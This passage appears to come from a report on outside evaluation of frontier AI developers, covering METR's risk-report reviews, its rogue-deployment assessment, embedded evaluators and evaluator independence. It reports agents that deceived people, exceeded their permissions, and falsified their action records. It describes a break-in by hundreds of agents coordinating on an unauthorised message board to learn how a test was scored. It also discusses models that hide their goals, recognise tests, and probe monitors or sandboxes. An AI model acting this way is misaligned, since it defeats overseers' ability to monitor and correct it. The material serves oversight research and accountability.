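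*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR reviewed the argument at Anthropic's request. METR first identified the argument's parts. Its three general claims were that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The argument also examined nine pathways to catastrophe, such as planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models and sabotaging decisions inside a major government. METR checked each part and whether low risk on all nine pathways would establish low risk overall.

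METR then asked for evidence that the public wouldn't see. Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and samples of data from earlier tests. It also filled in a checklist about the assumptions METR expected to rely on in its judgement. METR followed up with questions, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had made a whistleblowing complaint about the report.

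METR gave separate judgements on each claim's reasoning, the information behind it, and whether METR agreed with it. This is useful because a reviewer can find an argument weak but accept its conclusion on other grounds. METR also rated each problem by how much it threatened the main conclusion. For example, it objected that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal without ever mentioning it in its reasoning, so researchers who searched that reasoning might miss it. METR rated this problem significant, but thought such behaviour unlikely and agreed that the overall risk was low.

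METR also compared the public report with the full one, which readers can't do. It found that Anthropic had marked every redaction and had reasonable grounds for each. At METR's request, Anthropic added a summary of some redacted evidence about how its models differed in capability.

An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic must have resolved more than 11 of the original 23. METR helped here mainly by getting the company to improve its argument before publication.

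### Later reviews of Anthropic's reports

By March 2026 METR had stronger objections. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and that Anthropic's alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals. But METR was "Uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. Finding no such goals is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them.

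METR had two main reasons for its doubts. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. It had also given very little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself, mainly a small staff survey. METR wanted more predictions that could turn out to be wrong, such as which long tasks the model would fail.

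METR also looked for missing assumptions. Anthropic had listed the conditions under which its conclusion would apply to similar future models. METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale in a way that gives the model more opportunities for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. Without that condition, the argument that Claude poses little danger inside other developers would be much weaker.

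Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions during this review. In one answer, it disclosed that its experiments on whether the model could quietly carry out a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but thought undetected errors in the other experiments were slightly more likely.

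METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is reasonable to use in a March review, but it isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

Anthropic's separate argument about AI that automates research received a less favorable review. METR (2026) wrote in May that it did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion.

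In August, Anthropic organised its misalignment argument into eight main claims, several with subclaims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

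Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March, by contrast, redacted material had made little difference to METR's conclusions.

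Some invented numbers show why it matters which part of the argument is doing the work. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous hidden goal. If it does, it has a 2% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe covertly, and if it can, a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. The overall risk is

0.10 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the next model is ten times as likely to have the ability, the risk rises to 1%, even if its goals and the safeguards are no worse. A reviewer can therefore be right that the risk is low today but have little reason to expect it to stay low.

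A reviewer can also agree with a company's view of the risk but doubt that the company has applied its own rules correctly. METR did this in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), as part of a study with much deeper access. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

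The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing and verifying is premature. She thinks companies don't make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Anthropic's numbered claims partly address her complaint about structure, but in many of them Anthropic says only that something is "unlikely" or "somewhat likely". A reviewer can judge whether the evidence makes such a claim reasonable, but another competent reviewer might disagree. In March, METR was still asking for predictions that could be shown to be wrong.

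### The Frontier Risk Report

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR set the question itself rather than waiting for a company to publish an argument. It asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together whether AI agents working inside the companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026 could have started a rogue deployment, one that runs without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, details of how the company used and monitored AI, and private information about the models' abilities and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not require the companies' approval.

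METR grouped its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers what the agents were able to do, which METR assessed using information from the companies, six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks. Where results were easy to check, as in rebuilding a program or finding software flaws, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

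To assess motive, METR relied mostly on what agents had actually done, including incidents that the companies had reported to it privately. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations and to benchmarks of how models tend to behave. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The evidence that agents break rules to complete tasks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they seek control for its own sake.

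Opportunity depends on whether the company's safeguards would stop an attempt. Because of their design, the most advanced models had to write out the long chains of reasoning needed to solve hard problems, so monitors could read much of the planning behind a complicated action. The companies stated that they had not deliberately trained this reasoning to look legible. Such training would have made the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and had weaknesses.

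METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three, at least for a small rogue deployment. But they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The exercise had features of both AAL-1 and AAL-2, as Brundage and colleagues define them. METR studied how whole companies used AI, which goes well beyond an AAL-1 test of one system, but it had to accept some important statements from the companies. METR thinks regular exercises of this kind are a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk than testing one model at its release.

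### What the companies could withhold

METR published an account of the pilot's weaknesses. One was that a company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether more than four companies started. A company that disliked its private report would have had the most reason to leave, so the ones that remained could give too favourable a picture of the industry. The option to leave could also have given a company some influence over METR, even if the company never used it.

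Participants could also redact or anonymise anything private about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it calls subjective. It removed several interesting details that supported its main claims and did not tell readers about those redactions. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

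METR acknowledges that wanting to keep good working relationships with the companies affected its choices. Partly for that reason, it let companies withdraw without public notice. It also challenged redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. A simple change would be to name the participants before the work begins, which would prevent unnoticed withdrawals, though some companies might refuse to take part.

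## Evaluators who work inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on site (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). They can look things up directly, ask an engineer what a document leaves out, and notice when the engineer's answer doesn't match the document. By contrast, METR wrote its Frontier Risk Report mainly from what four companies sent in response to its questions.

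On-site evaluation can also be safer for the developer. A remote evaluator needs login details that travel over the internet, where someone might steal them. On site, evaluators can use company laptops in a supervised room, and staff can check what leaves the building. European Central Bank inspectors already work in lockable offices, with read-only access to a bank's systems. The drawback is that evaluators may overhear information about unrelated projects, or about problems that staff have never raised with management.

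### The first two visits

In March 2026, David Rein, a METR staff member, carried out the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer. He worked alone for three weeks, attacking Anthropic's agent monitoring with access to the live system. METR (2026) reports that he found several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about, that the company fixed one within a day, and that none severely undermined the main claims in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. At least one would have been very hard to find without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a good reason to let evaluators work inside the company.

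One person could cover only part of the monitoring system in three weeks. In its account, METR doesn't mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether a person reviews it in time. Few people could check the work, because Anthropic received the full 26-page report and only some of METR's staff saw even a redacted version.

The second visit followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, investigate why the agents had behaved as they did. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

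The investigators planned two days on site but needed six. While drafting their report, they found gaps in the evidence, so they asked how OpenAI had assembled its datasets and requested a fuller set of transcripts. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, far too many for people to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, which cost about $400,000 in API credits. The agents were often unreliable.

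Charnock and colleagues list other limits. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at OpenAI's infrastructure data. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts the agents had falsified the record of their actions. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

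These gaps matter most for the finding about motive. The investigators could read what the agents had written about their aims, but they couldn't rerun the model with, for example, the scoring rules openly displayed to see whether it would still attack. Their explanation fits the records, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test it.

### The chief executives' promises

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly. A company that says it has slowed down needs a way to prove it, so Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Alignment means how well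 a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too, but some safety researchers thought the pilots OpenAI announced in November fell short of that. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits their companies to much less.

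In October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* describes the team as six people with company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions, though it can require them to redact certain sensitive material. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

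A week later METR published the results of the same kind of exercise at a second company, OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks there stress-testing the company's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

A team of six is large for these visits but tiny compared with the company it evaluates. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. By his standard, six evaluators can't audit Anthropic as a whole, though they may well be able to answer a few carefully chosen questions about it.

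### Seven design choices

Charnock and colleagues, writing after the chief executives' promises but before the October announcement, divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven choices.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions for those agents; model alignment | All three, at a minimum |
| How to gather information | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with the access that employees doing similar work have |
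| How long to stay | A fixed period; until the work is finished; continuously | Continuously |
| When to assess | When the developer agrees; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms to agree | Access rights; security rules; evaluator independence; legal protection | All four, before the work starts |
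| What to publish | Nothing; the fact that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Where to take serious concerns | No set procedure; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | The senior employee, then the board; government later, for the gravest unresolved cases |

All three areas in the first row concern AI that the company uses internally, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. For monitoring, evaluators would check which activity the monitors cover, how accurate they are, and whether anyone acts on an alert in time. Coverage figures can mislead. For example, OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not cover the cybersecurity tests behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since extended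 its monitoring requirements.

Security controls have to hold when monitoring fails. An evaluator could check whether each agent has only the tools, data and computing power its task requires, or have a capable model try to get out of the company's own sandbox. Anthropic has reported that it sandboxes only some of its internal agents, so an evaluator might start by asking what the rest can reach. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tried this. Developers may resist it because attackers would also want the details of a company's defences.

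To assess alignment, they would have evaluators examine checkpoints during training. They cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Someone who tested only the finished model would see the final rate but wouldn't know which stage had raised it. Worse, a model could scheme openly halfway through training and then learn to leave the scheming out of its written reasoning. Evaluators would also judge whether today's alignment methods will work on the next models, partly by asking staff what they expect in three, six and twelve months. Those forecasts would be worth recording so that a later evaluator could check them.

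The three sources of information make up for each other's weaknesses. Documents may describe a process that staff no longer follow, and staff may be wrong about what their system does. Testing the system can show what actually happens, but it can also set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Both people and models may behave differently around an evaluator. Krywko describes research by Transluce in which frontier models adapted their behaviour to who seemed to be using them. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI laboratories. An evaluator working from a company laptop could easily look like such an employee, and might then see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

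Arithmetic supports the preference for a continuous stay. Suppose a fault begins at a random time and lasts four weeks before someone fixes it. A single three-week visit in a year has a 13% chance of overlapping with the fault, because the fault must start during the visit or in the four weeks before it, a window of seven weeks out of 52. Four evenly spaced visits raise the chance to 54%. Evaluators who are always there would be present for every such fault, though they might still miss it. Good records would improve the odds for short visits, but Charnock and colleagues warn that monitoring records can be incomplete.

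If continuous assessment isn't yet possible, they would accept regular reviews of flexible length, with extra ones after important events. They are wary of reviews that take place only when the developer agrees, because a company may be more eager to invite evaluators when it expects a good result. Unannounced visits, which food, drug and nuclear inspectors use, would show more ordinary conditions. But surprise visits are hard to arrange when evaluators need vetting, a laptop and scheduled interviews.

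They would make access the default and require the developer to tell the evaluator why it refused any request, because nobody can list in advance everything an investigation will need, as the requests for more transcripts at OpenAI showed. They also want the developer to promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Developers, for their part, worry that a candid report on their failures could end up in court. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

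Charnock and colleagues' proposals on publication and escalation would give the evaluator more power than METR had in any of the short visits. Evaluators would keep editorial control, and developers could redact sensitive details but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Charnock and colleagues also want a way to escalate concerns to government, but concede that it may be hard to establish while companies can decline to take part.

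Apollo Research's design, also from September 2026, starts from particular claims that evaluators should verify or falsify. A good claim to check would be that the company never rewards a model for what it writes in its private reasoning. Anthropic has disclosed that, because of a technical error, such reasoning affected the reward in 8% of training episodes. Staff who didn't know about the error could have repeated the claim in good faith, and an evaluator who inspected the training setup could have shown that it was false.

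Starting from claims makes it clearer what evidence would count and when the work is finished, but it can miss a danger that nobody has made a claim about. Embedded evaluators are there partly to notice such dangers, so it seems sensible to test a fixed list of claims and leave some time to look for other problems. Neither approach has to slow a company much at first. Charnock and colleagues take up a suggestion from Apollo Research that developers begin by running evaluators' tests on their own checkpoints, alongside training.

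### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports on the most ambitious embedded work so far. METR examined how much AI is accelerating the development of its successors, which can't be determined by testing a finished model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They started a month before Amodei's essay. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

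The team held about fifteen interviews with staff. It also saw figures on the stages of training, the computing power each used, staff numbers, and how much employees used AI. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

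The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, its estimates ran from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for this gap: the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

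Internal models made a difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, with the arrival of Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. The scores of unreleased models make that reading much harder to sustain. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

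METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR considered this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, and the causes are hard to separate when a company hires people and buys chips while its AI improves.

Readers can examine the benchmark evidence, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found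 some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

The missing evidence probably wouldn't have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions more of a problem for readers, because a second team might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. The report's view of what comes next is especially hard to check. Mowshowitz summarises METR as having seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

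Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. A detailed account of how one company had doubled its pace could help others do the same, which would work against the exercise's aim of making a slowdown possible. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic wrote there that the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly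 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording wasn't false, but a reader could reasonably have concluded that the company was some way below a figure it might already have passed. METR could have caught this without working inside Anthropic, since the company had also shown its private risk reports to evaluators who weren't embedded. But eleven weeks of data and interviews put METR in a better position to judge which wording was more accurate.

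The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR, went further than her colleagues' official review. She concluded from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

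### Growing close to the staff

An evaluator who spends months in an office gets to know the people there. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk and go for drinks with the staff on Friday, until "the staffers become almost your friends" and criticism becomes difficult. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

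This can happen without anyone being dishonest. An evaluator who likes an engineer may accept an explanation they would doubt from a stranger, or may come to share the company's sense of which risks are normal. The problem is hard to avoid because the conversations that inform evaluators can also start friendships. Chiodo himself says that auditors primarily need access to people, because giving them a million documents is no more use than giving them nothing.

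*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR was too close to Anthropic even before its evaluators began working inside the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it.

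Supporters reply that other industries have long put inspectors inside the organisations they oversee. Amodei cited banking in his essay. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners continuously on site at banks with assets over $500 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. Meat producers can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

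These industries also have rules meant to limit closeness, which suggests that regulators take the danger seriously and think they can manage it. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, and suggest similar waiting periods and rotating staff between reviews. Rotation is difficult when so few people are qualified, because each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from scratch. Barring everyone with past connections to a developer would exclude much of the available expertise.

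Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors are weaker precedents when it comes to power, because they work for the state and the company can't ask them to leave. An examiner who has become too friendly still has a supervisor at the agency and legal powers to fall back on. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, so METR's staff have a reason to stay on good terms even with people they don't like. METR has admitted that wanting to keep good working relationships influenced its choices in the Frontier Risk Report.

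There is some evidence that evaluators can work inside a company and remain critical of it. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR published an estimate that made the company's August statement look too reassuring, and the review METR published with it said that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold in July. Evaluators whom the company had thoroughly won over would probably have been gentler. But outsiders can't see what a more distant team would have written with the same access, and a few months is a short time to look for an effect that critics expect to grow over years.

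Charnock et al.'s most practical suggestion is to have colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the embedded team's findings. This would take fewer resources than rotation and would bring in someone who hadn't socialized with the developer's staff. But the reviewers would have to see the evidence, and after the March visit only some of METR's staff could read even a redacted report.

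## Who pays the evaluators and who controls what they publish

An evaluator with no friends at a developer can still depend on it for money or for permission to do further evaluations. The developer can also influence a report more directly by choosing who writes it and which facts they may publish. Other industries have dealt with most of these problems, and economists have tested one set of remedies in a large experiment.

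### When the company pays

A company that pays for its own audit can hire someone else next year if it dislikes the result. An auditor who wants the work again therefore has a reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt, even if this year's fee is fixed.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for embedded evaluation but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

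In October Anthropic wrote that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole easily passes that test. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. But Faculty is much smaller, and the managers running the project could depend heavily on this one client. Accenture and Anthropic also announced a joint group in December 2025 to help large organisations adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. A damaging finding about Claude could therefore cost Accenture sales as well as its evaluation fee.

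METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its money comes mainly from donations, with a small contract from the European AI Office, and it turns down donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It can therefore publish unfavourable findings without losing a fee. But donations have supported only a small organisation, with about 35 employees by the count Gyges cites. The best argument for evaluators paid by AI companies is that they could grow much faster.

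### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat and is reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who sent pollution readings to the state regulator.

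Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed several things at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- An independent team went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

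Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot in the air), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall relative to the differences between plants. Most of that fall came from the dirtiest plants.

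Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors. The experiment couldn't show how much each change contributed, though, because the researchers introduced all the changes together.

### What would work for AI

Paying auditors from a central fund would be the easiest part to copy. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit, their second-lowest grade, costs at least $1 million. Auditing five developers once a year at that grade would therefore cost at least $5 million a year, which is very little for companies of their size. Someone independent of the developers would have to run the fund.

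But central payment wouldn't solve METR's problem, because METR wants access from developers, not money. Since developers control that access, a closer equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be for an outside body to decide which evaluators a developer must give access to.

The choice of evaluator matters even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five equally competent teams would reach somewhat different estimates of a model's risk, with normally distributed errors. A company that could predict their views and picked the team with the lowest estimate would get a figure about 1.2 standard deviations below the average. Hiring several evaluators helps only if the company doesn't choose all of them because it expects low estimates.

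Random assignment would prevent this, but it requires a pool of auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had such a pool, but frontier AI has only a handful of qualified teams. Reassigning embedded evaluators at random every year would also waste much of what they had learned about a company's systems. A developer might instead keep a long-term team, while an outside body randomly selected a second team to recheck part of the first team's work.

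Rechecking can deter false reports even when the sample is small. If a second team repeats one measurement in five, chosen at random, an auditor who falsifies ten measurements has an 11% chance (0.8^10) that none of them will be rechecked. The method carries over well to benchmark scores and to counts of how many agent sessions a company monitors, but not to a judgement that catastrophic risk is low, because a second team has no instrument for measuring the true risk. For such judgements, evaluators could at least record forecasts that can be checked against later events.

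The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that broke the rules, so plant owners had reason to fear an honest report. An evaluator invited by an AI developer can usually only publish its findings. Similar reforms might therefore make reports on AI companies more honest without changing the companies' behaviour as much.

### Credits, donors and job offers

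Developers give METR free credits to use their models. Some of the credits cover testing, and it would be odd to charge an evaluator for checking a company's product. But METR also uses them for its own research and engineering, which makes them closer to a donation. Gyges argues that an organisation can't refuse cash, accept credits worth millions of dollars and still call its finances independent. Giving up the credits would be hard, because evaluators were already struggling to afford soaring computing costs, as Axios reported in July. A central fund could buy the credits instead. A developer could also promise a fixed amount for several years, so that it couldn't reduce or withdraw the credits after an unwelcome report.

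Gyges also traces the sources of METR's donations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its own primary funders are investors in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

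Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, maps similar links across the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and the charities behind the supposedly independent evaluators had similar ties to them. He argues that the structure affects public trust whatever the individuals intend, even if, as he expects defenders to reply, some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles.

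A donor two steps removed has much less influence over a report than a client does. Donors may have more effect on which evaluators exist at all, because funders tend to support people who share their view of the risks. Many of these funders worry about AI catastrophe, so the bias could as easily be towards alarm as towards the companies. METR's supporters also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and having a wider range of donors makes it easier to do without any one of them.

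Future employment is a more direct conflict. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out, citing METR's own disclosures, that one of the evaluators on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tells staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less, and many readers probably would.

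Other fields have firmer rules. The journal *PNAS* treats a competing interest as relevant if it arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. Two American heart associations let a panel member with a relevant tie discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An evaluation team could similarly let an expert with a conflict of interest explain the company's systems but not write the conclusions.

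### The AEF-1 standard and the Forum's letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. An evaluator completes a checklist and can publish the answers with its results. Under one clause, the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Another requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as shareholdings or current employment. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

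Bak-Coleman mainly objects that the questions are too narrow. The employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so it misses anyone who left last month or has an offer pending. One contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left that company, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention this. He also thinks the standard is too lenient about family and friends, and about donors with stakes in AI companies.

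The clause on control covers only the company under evaluation, so it wouldn't stop a rival from controlling the evaluator. In November OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it.

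The general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers many of the cases Bak-Coleman lists, but people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. Adding questions about the past four years and about job negotiations would take almost no effort and would close two of the gaps.

The AI Evaluator Forum went further in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September, the same day that Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories run evaluation organisations that would benefit if developers accepted the letter's five conditions. The table compares these conditions with terms that developers and evaluators have made public.

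| Condition in the letter | At Anthropic | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with developers, and no payment that depends on findings | METR takes no payment but uses free credits; Accenture receives payment and has other business with the company | METR takes no payment; Goodfire has had investment from Anthropic |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to publish disagreements | METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with others in talks | Pilots with four organisations |
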